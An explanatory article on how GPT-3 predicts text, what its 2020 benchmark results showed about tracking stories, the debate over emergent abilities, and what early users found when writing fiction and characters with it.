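# GPT-3's few-shot learning and the fictional characters it could write

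## What GPT-3 is and what it was trained to do

GPT-3 is a language model, a program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. The AI company OpenAI made it public in May 2020 in the paper *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), which describes a neural network with 175 billion adjustable numbers, ten times as many as any earlier model of its kind. OpenAI trained it only to predict what comes next in text that came mostly from the web.

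When people typed in the opening of a story, GPT-3 could continue it with characters who kept a name, a manner of speaking and a set of aims for pages, although nothing in its training task was specific to characters. The training data had no labels for who was speaking or what anyone wanted, and OpenAI gave no reward for a consistent plot. Researchers have since tried to explain how prediction produces such characters, and whether anything inside the network corresponds to them. Both questions depend on what the network computes and what its training rewarded.

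### Predicting the next token

GPT-3 processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. It uses the same scheme as its predecessor, GPT-2, with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes this scheme, which usually gives a frequent word its own token and splits a rare word into several. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) converted 16.2 billion words from web pages into 22.9 billion tokens, or about 0.7 words per token.

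A language model of this type assigns a probability to a whole text by multiplying together the probabilities of its tokens, each one computed from the tokens before it:

$$P(x_1, \ldots, x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$$

This is an exact identity in probability theory, so a model that got every next-token probability right would also get the probability of every complete story right.

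Training scores the model by its loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next:

$$L = -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$$

Take the line "Tom saw the dog and ran", and suppose that each word is one token. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

| Token | Probability given the text before it | Negative log |
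|---|---|---|
| Tom | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| saw | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| the | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| dog | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| and | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| ran | 0.20 | 1.61 |

The product of the six probabilities is 0.00002, and the average of the right-hand column is 1.80. Suppose an earlier paragraph in the story says Tom is terrified of dogs. A model that uses this paragraph might give "ran" a probability of 0.6 instead of 0.2. The loss on that token falls from 1.61 to 0.51, and the average for the line falls to 1.62. The formula has no term for Tom's fear, which affects training only by changing how predictable one word is.

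During training, a procedure called gradient descent repeatedly computes the loss on a large batch of text and shifts all the network's adjustable numbers slightly in the direction that lowers it. GPT-3's full-sized batches held 3.2 million tokens each, and it trained on 300 billion tokens in total. The loss cannot reach zero, however long training lasts. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) formally defines the minimum as the conditional entropy, the uncertainty about the next token that remains even for a predictor with the true probabilities. Stories have a lot of this uncertainty, since Tom could also freeze or call the dog over.

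The training objective also "weights every token equally", regardless of importance, which Brown and colleagues listed among GPT-3's limitations. Getting the murderer's name wrong on the last page of a mystery counts as one badly predicted token, the same as misplacing a comma.

OpenAI had a quantitative reason to expect that a much bigger network would predict text better. Kaplan and colleagues studied models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss falls as a power of model size. Each doubling in size cuts the loss by about 5%, as long as data and computing power are not the bottleneck. If this rule holds, a model one hundred times larger would have a loss about 30% lower. Brown and colleagues found that the related trend for computing power continued up to GPT-3 with at most a slight departure. These curves could not show how a given drop in loss would affect a story the model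 wrote.

### Turning a predictor into a writer

GPT-3 generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token. A program gives it some opening text, called the prompt, and gets back a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. No separate outline or character sheet passes from one step to the next. If the program happens to draw "sister" where "wife" was also likely, every later prediction is based on text that says "sister".

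Users can adjust the draw. The network's raw output is a score $u$ for each token, and a setting called temperature, written $t$, controls how those scores turn into probabilities:

$$P(\text{token } k) = \frac{\exp(u_k / t)}{\sum_{j} \exp(u_j / t)}$$

At $t = 1$, the program uses the model's probabilities unchanged. Suppose that after "Tom saw the dog and" only three continuations were possible: "ran" at 60%, "froze" at 30% and "sang" at 10%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes these to about 78%, 20% and 2%. Raising it to 2 gives about 47%, 33% and 19%. As the temperature approaches zero, the chance of picking the most likely token approaches 100%.

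A language model's most probable text tends to be dreadful. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) gave a version of GPT-2 the start of a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. A search for high-probability continuations soon produced the name of a Mexican university over and over. They traced such loops to a feedback effect in which each repetition of a phrase makes the next more probable. Sampling from the unaltered probabilities instead produced text about cattle called "Bolivian Cavalleros", with little connection to the prompt. The cause was the tens of thousands of tokens that are each very unlikely but together are not. If each draw had a 2% chance of landing on a senseless token, a 200-token passage would contain at least one about 98% of the time, and the model would then have to continue from it.

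Their remedy, nucleus sampling, draws only from the smallest set of top tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen share $p$. With $p = 0.9$ in the example above, "sang" is excluded and Tom runs in two-thirds of the continuations. Brown and colleagues used this method at temperature 1 with $p = 0.9$ for poems in their paper, and OpenAI released a set of unfiltered GPT-3 samples at temperature 1 with $p = 0.85$.

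These settings affect how well a story holds together. *Decoding Methods for Neural Narrative Generation* (2020) informally compared machine-written stories produced with nucleus sampling and with top-k sampling, which keeps a fixed number of candidates (here 40). In that comparison, nucleus sampling tended to give vivid stories that strayed from their topic. Top-k results varied wildly, and the ones that stayed on topic for several paragraphs were mostly dull. A wandering plot may therefore be partly due to the sampling settings as well as the model, and a single sample is weak evidence about either.

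### What OpenAI trained it on

GPT-3's context window, the text it can take into account at once, is 2,048 tokens. That is about 1,400 words at 0.7 words per token, and OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?* puts it at about 1,500. The prompt and the continuation share this space. Once a story outgrows it, the earliest sentences drop out, so a character's introduction on page one cannot directly affect what GPT-3 writes on page ten. OpenAI says its larger current models accept up to hundreds of thousands of tokens.

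The training text came from five sources. Brown and colleagues chose to sample more often from those they judged to be of higher quality, rather than in proportion to size.

| Source | Share of training mix | Size in tokens | Times seen in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl (filtered web pages) | 60% | 410 billion | 0.44 |
| WebText2 (pages linked from Reddit) | 22% | 19 billion | 2.9 |
| Books1 | 8% | 12 billion | 1.9 |
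| Books2 | 8% | 55 billion | 0.43 |
| English Wikipedia | 3% | 3 billion | 3.4 |

(The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.) Even the web portion leaned toward edited prose, because the team filtered Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, using a classifier trained to tell curated text, including Wikipedia and books, from raw pages. They favoured pages that scored as more like the curated text.

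Each of the two book collections supplied about 24 billion of the 300 billion training tokens, so roughly one token in six came from a book. The 2020 paper called them "internet-based books corpora" and gave no breakdown by genre, so outsiders cannot tell how much was fiction. More details emerged in a copyright suit that authors brought against OpenAI. The company had obtained both collections from LibGen, a library of pirated books, according to *OpenAI Must Share Communications, Testify on Pirated Datasets* (Hershberger, 2025). They are believed to have contained more than 100,000 books, according to a news report on ArcaMax. OpenAI stopped training on them in late 2021 and deleted them in 2022, according to a timeline compiled from court papers by ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025), a site about AI copyright cases.

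People appear throughout the web pages GPT-3 was trained on, as well as the books, in interviews, anecdotes, arguments and amateur fiction. The model was trained on all this text in blocks of 2,048 tokens, often with several short documents in one block. A special marker separated the documents so that the model could learn that text before the marker was unrelated to text after it.

### The parts of a transformer

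GPT-3 is a transformer, a type of neural network that processes all the tokens in its window in parallel and lets each one draw on those before it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) sets out a way of describing these networks that many later studies of their inner workings have adopted.

The network first converts each token into a vector, which in GPT-3 is a list of 12,288 numbers. The vector then passes through 96 layers, each of which computes something from it and adds the result back in. Elhage and colleagues call this running total the residual stream. Information that one layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them removes it. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final token into the 50,257 scores from which the next token is drawn.

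Each layer has a part that works on each token's vector separately and a set of attention heads, which are the only components that move information between tokens. A head assigns weights, which add up to one, to the current token and each earlier one that it can reach. It then adds a weighted sum of information from those tokens to the residual stream at the current position. GPT-3 has 96 heads in each layer, or 9,216 in all, and in some layers they reach only nearby tokens. In the story about Tom, a head could carry something from "terrified of dogs" to the word "and", where the network has to predict "ran", but this doesn't establish that one does. Elhage and colleagues worked out such mechanisms in detail only for toy models with one or two layers, and wrote that they were very far from being able to do the same for large ones.

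The 175 billion adjustable numbers are the network's weights, also called parameters. Training sets them, and they stay fixed while the model writes. Activations, which include the residual stream, are the numbers the network computes from a particular text, and they differ for every prompt. A full window produces about 2.4 billion residual-stream values, counting one vector per token after each layer. If GPT-3 represents a newly invented character, the representation has to be in the activations, because the weights are the same whether the story is about Tom or someone else.

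### Prompts, base models and post-training

In-context learning is a change in a model's behaviour that comes from the text in its prompt, with no change to its weights. The usual method before GPT-3 was fine-tuning, in which developers train a model further on thousands of examples of one task, producing new weights. Brown and colleagues instead put the examples in the prompt, and defined three settings. Few-shot prompting gives the model several worked examples, typically between 10 and 100 in their tests, followed by a new case to complete. One-shot prompting gives a single example, and zero-shot prompting gives only an instruction in ordinary language. A few-shot prompt for fiction might contain several short descriptions of people, each followed by a line that person says, and end with a new description for which the model writes the line.

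Brown and colleagues meant terms such as "few-shot learning" to leave open whether GPT-3 picks up a new task from the prompt or recognises one from its training. They thought the answer might vary from task to task.

GPT-3 in 2020 was a base model, trained only to predict the next token, and it could be awkward to use. Given the request "Write a story about a lighthouse keeper", a base model may well continue with a second and third writing exercise, since such a sentence often appears in a list of exercises. Users who wanted the story got better results by typing its title and first sentences.

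Post-training turns a base model into an assistant that answers in preferred ways. Developers typically train the model further on examples of good responses, then reward it for responses that human or automated judges prefer. Brown and colleagues had already named learning from human judgments and reinforcement learning as promising next steps, because they thought scaling up pure prediction would probably reach its limits.

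OpenAI withdrew the original GPT-3 base models from its public service on 4 January 2024, so outside researchers can no longer rerun a 2020 experiment on them. It offered a replacement that OpenAI's *davinci-002* page describes as "not trained with instruction following", but a third-party list, *OpenAI API Shutdown Dates 2026*, gives 28 September 2026 as the closing date for that model too. Almost all widely used models in 2026 have gone through post-training. The characters a current assistant writes reflect both next-token prediction and whatever post-training added, and the two are hard to separate without the base model to compare.

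## What the 2020 paper's tests showed

GPT-3 was the largest of eight models that Brown and colleagues trained for their paper, and the smallest had 125 million parameters. Each model trained on 300 billion tokens. The team gave all eight the same tasks in the zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot settings. The weights stayed fixed during the tests, so any difference between one model's scores in the three settings had to come from the prompt. Comparing the eight models showed how the benefit of examples changed with size.

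On multiple-choice tests, the team did not have the models write answers, but computed the probability that a model assigned to each possible answer as a continuation of the prompt and took the most probable one as its choice. They usually averaged the probability per token so that long answers were not penalized for their length. A high score therefore means that the model assigns higher probability to good endings than to bad ones, which is weaker evidence about what it would write on its own.

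### How the benefit of examples grew with size

Few-shot accuracy, averaged over 42 tests, rose faster with model size than zero-shot accuracy did. Brown and colleagues warned against treating this average as a rigorous benchmark. The pattern is easier to see in a single task, in which they inserted a random punctuation mark or space between the letters of a word, as in "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n", and the model had to write the original word.

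| Parameters | Accuracy with one example | Accuracy with 100 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 1.2% | 4.2% |
| 6.7 billion | 3.5% | 11.0% |
| 13 billion | 6.6% | 27.3% |
| 175 billion (GPT-3) | 45.4% | 67.2% |

GPT-3 scored only 8.3% with no examples. One example raised its score by 37 percentage points, and another 99 raised it by 22 more. The 1.3-billion-parameter model gained only three points from those 99 examples. Accuracy rose more steeply with the number of examples in larger models, and an instruction in plain English also helped.

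Brown and colleagues thought GPT-3 was learning this task from the prompt, because it mostly failed without examples and such puzzles are unlikely to be common on the web. Later experiments tested whether examples teach a task or merely identify it. Even with 100 examples, GPT-3 correctly restored only 0.4% of words spelled backwards. All these puzzles may be difficult partly because the model receives text as tokens, which are chunks of words, and has to work out which letters they contain.

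Examples also helped more on some tasks than on others. They added little or nothing on some tests of common sense, but on SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension test, GPT-3's score rose from 59.5 with no examples to 69.8 with several.

The team also tested whether GPT-3 could use an invented word in a sentence after reading its definition. The prompt began with a human-written example about a "whatpu", a small furry animal. GPT-3 then wrote sentences for five more words in one sitting, and the team did not retry or omit any. Told that a "Gigamuru" is a Japanese musical instrument, it wrote "I have a Gigamuru that my uncle gave me as a gift". For "screeg", meaning to swing a sword at something, it used the past tense "screeghed".

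An invented character poses a similar problem, because the model has to use facts that appear only in the prompt. But the paper's demonstration had only five sentences, all unscored and from the largest model, so it is not evidence that the ability grew with model size.

### Predicting how a story continues

Of the paper's tests, LAMBADA comes closest to measuring how well a model tracks people through a story. Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues (2016), in *The LAMBADA dataset*, collected about 10,000 passages from unpublished novels, averaging 75 tokens each. The task is to predict the last word of each passage. They kept only passages where two people in a row guessed that word from the whole text and ten guesses from the final sentence alone all failed, which was about one candidate in 25.

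In one passage, Gabriel, Heather and Flannery discuss a craftsman, and the last sentence is "And Polish, to boot," said ____. The answer is Gabriel, which a reader can work out only by following the conversation. Proper nouns make up 48% of the answers. The answer appears earlier in more than 80% of the passages, so a model can often succeed by copying the right word. None of the models that Paperno and colleagues tested in 2016 got more than 1% right.

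GPT-3 scored 76.2% with no examples, 72.5% with one and 86.4% with 15. The score dropped with one example because the format changed. With no examples, the model just continued the passage. Nothing in the prompt indicated that the answer was a single word ending the sentence, so the model also gave probability to other reasonable continuations. After "a ball, a glove, and a", for example, "new" is a sensible next word but counts as wrong.

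The one-shot and few-shot versions used a fill-in-the-blank layout, with a gap at the end of the passage and an arrow pointing to the missing word. Several examples show that exactly one word belongs in the gap. Brown and colleagues suggested that one example was too few for the models to recognise the pattern, so the unfamiliar layout helped them little. Small models did badly even with 15 examples.

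| Parameters | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 42.7% | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| 1.3 billion | 63.6% | 58.3% | 57.0% |
| 2.7 billion | 67.1% | 61.1% | 78.1% |
| 13 billion | 72.5% | 69.0% | 81.3% |
| 175 billion | 76.2% | 72.5% | 86.4% |

An appendix also gives a score of 77.8% for LAMBADA without the blanks, barely above the zero-shot result. Most of the ten-point gain therefore seems to come from learning what kind of answer to give, so the zero-shot score is the better guide to how well GPT-3 followed the passages.

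In StoryCloze, the model picks the right ending to a five-sentence story. In one item, Bob has an empty tank and an empty wallet. A cashier pays for his petrol after he promises to come back with the money, and he drives home grateful. In one possible ending, Bob believes there are good people in the world, and in the other he reflects on how unfriendly the world is. In HellaSwag, the model picks the best continuation of a description of an activity or a set of instructions, and the wrong answers were selected to fool language models. Winogrande tests whether a model can tell which of two things mentioned earlier a later phrase refers to.

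| Test | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot | Best earlier result | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 76.2% | 72.5% | 86.4% | 68.0% | not given |
| StoryCloze | 83.2% | 84.7% | 87.7% | 91.8% (fine-tuned) | not given |
| HellaSwag | 78.9% | 78.1% | 79.3% | 85.6% (fine-tuned) | 95.6% |
| Winogrande | 70.2% | 73.2% | 77.7% | 84.6% (fine-tuned) | 94.0% |

GPT-3 set a record only on LAMBADA. On the other three tests, it scored four to seven points below models trained specifically for the task, and where the paper gives a human score, people scored about 16 points higher than GPT-3. Giving GPT-3 examples hardly changed its score on HellaSwag, possibly because choosing a plausible continuation is already close to what a language model does in training.

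### Where GPT-3 did little better than chance

GPT-3 was much weaker at determining how two pieces of text were related. The task in Word in Context (WiC) is to determine whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 scored 49.4% with 32 examples, compared with 50% for guessing, and rewording the prompt did not produce a strong result. The task in Adversarial Natural Language Inference (ANLI) is to determine whether a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it or does neither. GPT-3's few-shot scores on ANLI's three rounds were 36.8%, 34.0% and 40.2%, compared with 33% for guessing. The smaller models scored close to chance.

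These failures matter for fiction because a story should not contradict itself, but they do not show that GPT-3 ignored contradictions when it wrote. ANLI requires the model to name the relation between two texts, while writing a consistent story only requires it to give contradictory sentences a low probability. GPT-3 did well on StoryCloze, which directly compares the probabilities the model gives to possible story endings.

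Brown and colleagues suspected that the left-to-right design was partly responsible, because the model cannot reread the first text after reading the second. They proposed training a model of similar size that could use context from both directions. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) later reported that this was not needed to score above chance on WiC, since Google's PaLM, a left-to-right model with 540 billion parameters, had done so.

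### Overlap with the training data

A model trained on much of the web may have seen the test questions. OpenAI tried to remove overlapping text before training, but a bug left some of it in, especially in long documents such as books. Retraining would have cost too much, so the team flagged every test item that shared a run of words with any training document (13 words for the story tests) and scored the remaining items separately.

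LAMBADA overlapped most with the training data of the story tests, with 2,209 of its 5,153 passages flagged. The check also flagged 152 of 10,042 items in HellaSwag, two of 1,871 in StoryCloze and none in Winogrande. GPT-3 scored 86.9% on LAMBADA's flagged passages and 86.0% on the rest, so memorisation probably did little to raise its score. The unflagged items could happen to be easier, which would hide an effect of memorisation, but Brown and colleagues considered this unlikely, partly because small models, which have less capacity to memorise, showed similar differences.

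Separately, *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025) found that HellaSwag contained grammatical errors, obviously implausible wrong answers, and items that a model could solve without the context. Some of GPT-3's 79% score may therefore reflect how the answers were worded. Developers were still reporting HellaSwag scores for new models in 2025.

Benchmarks of this kind also become less useful as models improve. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a study of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 showed high or very high saturation, meaning that the leading models' scores were too close together to show reliably which model was better. The 2020 scores are still useful for comparing GPT-3 with its smaller versions, which were given the same tests under the same conditions.

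### Two meanings of "emergence"

Researchers often call GPT-3's abilities emergent, a word with two meanings that are easy to confuse. In the first sense, an ability is emergent if nobody specified it. OpenAI's training objective for GPT-3 did not include unscrambling words or choosing endings for stories. Few-shot learning and the writing of characters are both clearly emergent in this sense.

The second meaning concerns scale. Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' results. On a graph, performance stays near chance up to some model size and then climbs. Their definition draws on a broader scientific idea, associated with the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different", that changes in quantity can produce changes in kind.

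Arithmetic was one of their main examples. In Brown and colleagues' tests, the 13-billion-parameter model got fewer than 10% of three-digit additions right, while GPT-3 got 80.2%. Symbol removal is a less clear case. Wei's *137 emergent abilities of large language models* lists the use of examples in this task as emergent at 13 billion parameters. But from the smallest of the eight models to the largest, few-shot accuracy was 0.1%, 0.3%, 2.2%, 4.2%, 6.6%, 11.0%, 27.3% and 67.2%, which looks more like steady acceleration than a sudden jump.

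In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that such jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. An addition counts as correct only if every digit is right. If a model gets each digit right with probability $p$, and errors are independent, its chance of getting all $k$ digits right is

$$P(\text{all correct}) = p^k$$

For a five-digit answer, this gives:

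| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all five right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 99% | 95% |

The steady progress in the left-hand column appears as a steep climb in the right-hand column. According to Quanta Magazine, the sudden improvement in addition became gradual when Schaeffer and colleagues used measures that gave credit for partly correct answers.

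The same arithmetic could make a model seem to gain the ability to write coherent stories suddenly. If each sentence in a 50-sentence story had a 5% chance of contradicting something earlier, only about 8% of the stories would be free of contradictions. If the chance were 1%, about 61% would be. A reader who judged only whole stories would see a dramatic change, although each sentence's chance of a contradiction had fallen by four percentage points.

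Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. On six tasks, they found that the probability of the correct answer improved in small models while accuracy stayed flat. They argued that all-or-nothing scoring could not fully explain the jumps, because jumps also appeared in multiple-choice tests, which have no partly correct answers. Du and colleagues, quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), plotted performance against training loss instead of model size. They found that some abilities appeared only below a certain loss, even with continuous scoring.

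Researchers still disagree about whether language models gain abilities suddenly as they grow. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, concludes that smoother scoring removes some jumps in performance but not others, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the suddenness as contested. The pattern is clearer in GPT-3's story tests, where zero-shot accuracy rose gradually with model size. Models with 125 million, 1.3 billion, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters scored 34%, 55%, 71% and 79% on HellaSwag, and 63%, 73%, 80% and 83% on StoryCloze.

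### News articles and longer passages

The tests described so far scored single words or ready-made answers. To assess longer writing, Brown and colleagues asked people to distinguish GPT-3's news articles from real ones. Given only the first sentence of a news story, GPT-3 often treated it as a tweet and wrote replies. The team fixed this by putting three earlier news articles in the prompt, followed by the title and subtitle of the article they wanted.

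The researchers took 25 titles from the news site newser.com and had each model write articles of about 200 words. A program chose among five versions by length, so the researchers could not pick the best. About 80 Americans per model then rated a mixture of real and generated articles on a scale from "very likely written by a human" to "very likely written by a machine". For comparison, another group rated articles from a deliberately bad control model, which had 160 million parameters, was given no sample articles and had extra randomness added to its output.

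| Source of the generated articles | Approximate length | Readers' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Control model | 200 words | 86% |
| 125-million-parameter model | 200 words | 76% |
| 13-billion-parameter model | 200 words | 55% |
| GPT-3 | 200 words | 52% |
| Control model | 500 words | 88% |
| GPT-3 | 500 words | 52% |

Accuracy here excludes "I don't know" answers, and guessing would give 50%. The 500-word test was a smaller follow-up with 12 Reuters stories and a single sample article in the prompt. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 48% to 57%, so readers may have been slightly able to spot GPT-3's work.

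These results show that readers had trouble recognising the articles as machine-written, but not that the articles were coherent. Participants were not allowed to look anything up, and Brown and colleagues noted that repetition and non sequiturs were often too subtle for readers to notice. Readers found it easiest to identify an article about the actor Joaquin Phoenix and a tuxedo. He wavers over whether to wear the suit, and the television host Megyn Kelly tells him three times in a row that he can change his mind. Even so, readers attributed the article to a human in about 39% of their definite judgments.

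Brown and colleagues reported that in longer texts, GPT-3 sometimes repeated ideas, contradicted itself, included irrelevant sentences or paragraphs, and began to "lose coherence over sufficiently long passages". They did not say how often these problems occurred or how long a passage had to be before it lost coherence.

The texts in these tests were short. LAMBADA uses a paragraph, StoryCloze uses five sentences, and the longest news articles were about 500 words. At 0.7 words per token, 500 words is roughly 700 tokens, or a third of GPT-3's context window. The people in news reports also rarely need a distinctive voice or a motive that develops, as characters in fiction do. No test in the paper followed a character through a long story, so the first evidence of how GPT-3 handled this came from people who used it to write fiction.

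## What early users found when they asked GPT-3 for fiction

OpenAI gave selected people access to GPT-3 through a web service in mid-2020, and some of them spent that summer writing fiction with it. They posted stories, parodies and invented conversations online, often with the prompts they had used. One of the largest collections is *GPT-3 Creative Fiction* by Gwern Branwen, an essayist who had earlier trained GPT-2 to write poetry. These posts are the earliest evidence of what GPT-3 did with a character over more than a paragraph, but the people who posted them chose which samples to show.

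### Setting up a character without training

Users generally had to fine-tune GPT-2 to get a particular kind of writing from it. With GPT-3, they described what they wanted at the top of the prompt and let the model continue. Gwern found that a line announcing a new essay by Gwern Branwen was enough to produce an uncanny imitation of Gwern's own prose, and that labelling lines with two speakers' names turned the model into a chatbot. Another early user, Andrew Mayne, held conversations with historical figures such as Ada Lovelace. In *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a user introduced the physicist Stephen Hawking in two sentences, describing him as very smart and promising clear, correct answers. The character answered "Two, of course" when asked how many cookies there are on two plates with one cookie each.

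GPT-3's training data included a lot about Hawking and Lovelace, so the model could draw on it when given only a name. Fable, a studio that makes interactive stories, gave the model much more detail for Lucy, the eight-year-old heroine of Neil Gaiman and Dave McKean's *Wolves in the Walls*. Fable's *Giving Characters Life With GPT3* prints most of the prompt behind a video in which Lucy exchanges messages with a guest. It has eight short notes on Lucy, who is superstitious, daydreams, and likes mysteries, science and drawing. It also has a seven-point outline of the conversation, in which Lucy cannot sleep because of the full moon, asks whether the guest has ever seen a shooting star, makes a secret wish and says goodnight.

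Lucy pursues an aim throughout the video, but people at Fable had written that aim into the prompt, along with the two opening lines and one later line. GPT-3 supplied the rest of the wording. Fable disclosed this and warned that without an artist, generative AI "inevitably goes off the rails".

The prompt below, invented for illustration, sets up a character who has no existence outside it.

| Part | Text | What it fixes |
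|---|---|---|
| Frame | From the Sallow Bay Courier's interviews with local tradespeople. | The kind of text, here an edited newspaper interview |
| Name | This week we visit Odile Renn. | A label that later sentences can repeat and attach facts to |
| Description | Renn, 71, mends clocks. She distrusts anything with a battery and is saving to buy back the boat her father lost at cards. | Facts, a dislike and an aim |
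| First exchange | We asked whether she owned a telephone. "I own a door," said Renn. "People knock on it." | Her voice, and the pattern of one question and one short answer |
| Second exchange | We asked how long a repair takes. "Less time than the asking," said Renn, and held out her hand for our watch. | Evidence that the curtness is a habit, and that answers can include gestures |
| Opening line | We asked what she would do if someone else bought the boat. Renn put down her screwdriver. " | The situation, and who speaks next |

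The prompt ends with an open quotation mark, so almost any likely continuation is something Renn says. But both of her answers in the examples are put-downs, which makes a third likely even though a question about her father's boat might call for something else. A user who wanted a softer side to Renn would have to show it in one of the exchanges.

Gwern learned the value of including examples in a prompt while trying to get GPT-3 to parody Harry Potter in the style of famous authors. When the prompt only asked for a parody, GPT-3 instead wrote rude one-line reviews of classic novels, or fan fiction with a self-indulgent preface. After Gwern added the first few sentences of one parody to the prompt, the model produced dozens in other styles.

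The frame can change the quality of the writing as well as its genre. In *GPT-3: Using Fiction to Demonstrate How Prompts Impact Output Quality*, Arram Sabeti, another early user, kept the same invented title and author ("They Come From The Earth", by John Vickersonik) and varied only the line above them. The four versions of that line described the text as an award-winning short story, a short story, a story its author hoped readers would "plz enjoy", and a story from fanfiction.net. Sabeti ran each prompt until it had produced five story openings and published all twenty. The "award winning" openings had more elaborate sentences, and the fanfiction.net ones had more spelling and grammatical errors.

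This is the closest to an unselected sample among the early posts, although Sabeti left out four of the 24 runs because they produced something other than a story, such as a copyright notice. Sabeti also knew which prompt each opening came from and had predicted the ranking beforehand. The narrator of one "award winning" opening has the name of the imaginary author in the prompt, John Huckleberry Vickersonik. He is ten, and he says in one sentence that he is one of the youngest people in town and that he has been seeing the creatures for longer than anyone else there.

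### What stayed constant and what broke

Sabeti's best-known story, "Barry", is a comic tale in the style of the novelist Terry Pratchett, in which Death comes for a man who is not ready to die. To produce it for *AI Fan Fiction* (2020), Sabeti wrote a script that started from a title and first sentence, showed twelve possible continuations, added the chosen one to the text and repeated the process.

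Death has a stable voice for most of the story. He speaks in capitals, sighs often and answers pleas with dry corrections ("THERE IS NO READINESS, ONLY PUNCTUALITY"). He gives the man three seconds and counts them down correctly across several lines of argument. When the man says he died in a flood, Death objects that there was no flood and is still puzzling over this after the man has gone. Later the man becomes the new Death, and the capitals mostly pass to him while the old Death begins to speak in ordinary type. A model that had only linked the word "Death" with capitals would not have made that switch.

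The man is much less stable. He says he wants most to live, and Death grants his wish. Moments later he returns and says he started the flood to meet Death, though he has just agreed that there was no flood. His wish to live is never mentioned again. The new Death, now called Barry, does not always speak in capitals. The old Death picks the name Doug, but the narration still calls him Death. Sabeti ended the story before it outgrew the context window, so the model still had access to the earlier lines when it produced these inconsistencies.

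In one of Gwern's dialogues, the character is a language model. The opening lines introduce it as GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters. It keeps this identity and a cool, slightly evasive manner through a long interview about consciousness and suffering. When the interviewer asks what is inside it, the character answers, "A billion parameters." The answer fits the character, but GPT-3, which wrote the line, has more than a hundred times as many.

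The character's opinions are less consistent than its identity. It says that GPT-2 can't suffer for the same reasons that humans can't, then insists, when challenged, that it said humans can. It denies having any internal representation between its input and its predictions, but later agrees that its layers contain causal models of the world. These remarks are lines for a character whom the prompt had described as a different model, so they are not testimony about the network that wrote them.

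Characters could also go wrong by picking up parts of the prompt that did not belong to them. Gwern asked for folk tales by addressing a helpful AI assistant as "Grandma". He began the set with Curie, a smaller version of GPT-3, because the largest version kept returning errors. At the end of one tale, the storyteller starts speaking as the listener, praising the story and telling Grandma how cute she is. In the next, the hero, a cat, makes friends with "an AI created by OpenAI", a phrase from the assistant's introduction. The cat also befriends a rabbit, but a little later he is terrified that a rabbit has come to eat him.

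### AI Dungeon and its Dragon model

Many more people met GPT-3's characters through AI Dungeon, a game in which the player types any action and a language model writes what happens next. Nick Walton launched it in April 2019 with a story about an adventurer hunting the necromancer who killed their family, according to 50 Years of Text Games' *2019*. The first version "could almost never form a cohesive story", Walton admitted in *AI Dungeon*, the announcement of a new model called Dragon, which was based on GPT-3. In Publishers Weekly's *AI Storytelling Game May Expand Publishing's Horizons* (2020), Janelle Shane, who writes about the oddities of machine-generated text, said GPT-3 had "noticeably more coherence" and a much larger memory than its predecessor.

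People also used AI Dungeon to test GPT-3 indirectly, but the results were poor evidence of what GPT-3 could do. Walton (2020) warned that GPT-2 wrote the first reply to any custom prompt, to block this kind of access, and that his company had fine-tuned Dragon, its GPT-3 model, for the game. The game also gave the model only about the last 1,000 tokens of a story, roughly half of what GPT-3 could take in, so a character who forgot something in AI Dungeon might have remembered it if GPT-3 had been used directly.

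Fine-tuning also introduced unwanted characters. Players complained that figures such as a "Count Grey" kept appearing in their adventures. Gwern thought they came from the fine-tuning text, which turned out in 2021 to be badly written and full of violent and abusive material. A character learned in fine-tuning becomes part of the weights and can appear in any story, unlike Odile Renn, who exists only in her prompt.

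### When the early facts dropped out

The prompt for Odile Renn is 94 words, or about 135 tokens, which leaves room for roughly 1,300 more words in GPT-3's 2,048-token window. After that, the description starts to drop out. GPT-3 would probably keep her way of talking longer than her history, because each new answer is another example of how she talks. The boat would be lost unless a recent sentence mentioned it. Gwern similarly observed that question-and-answer formats suffer less from the short window because the model can pick up the pattern from its own earlier answers.

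When Sabeti wrote longer fiction, deleting the oldest parts of a story to make room caused GPT-3 to lose track of what had happened. *AI Fan Fiction* had GPT-3 summarize long stretches of the story and used the summaries in place of the full text. This can be repeated as the story grows, but a summary keeps only what seemed important when it was made. A later chapter can't bring back a boat that the summary left out, and every later chapter builds on any mistake the summary contains.

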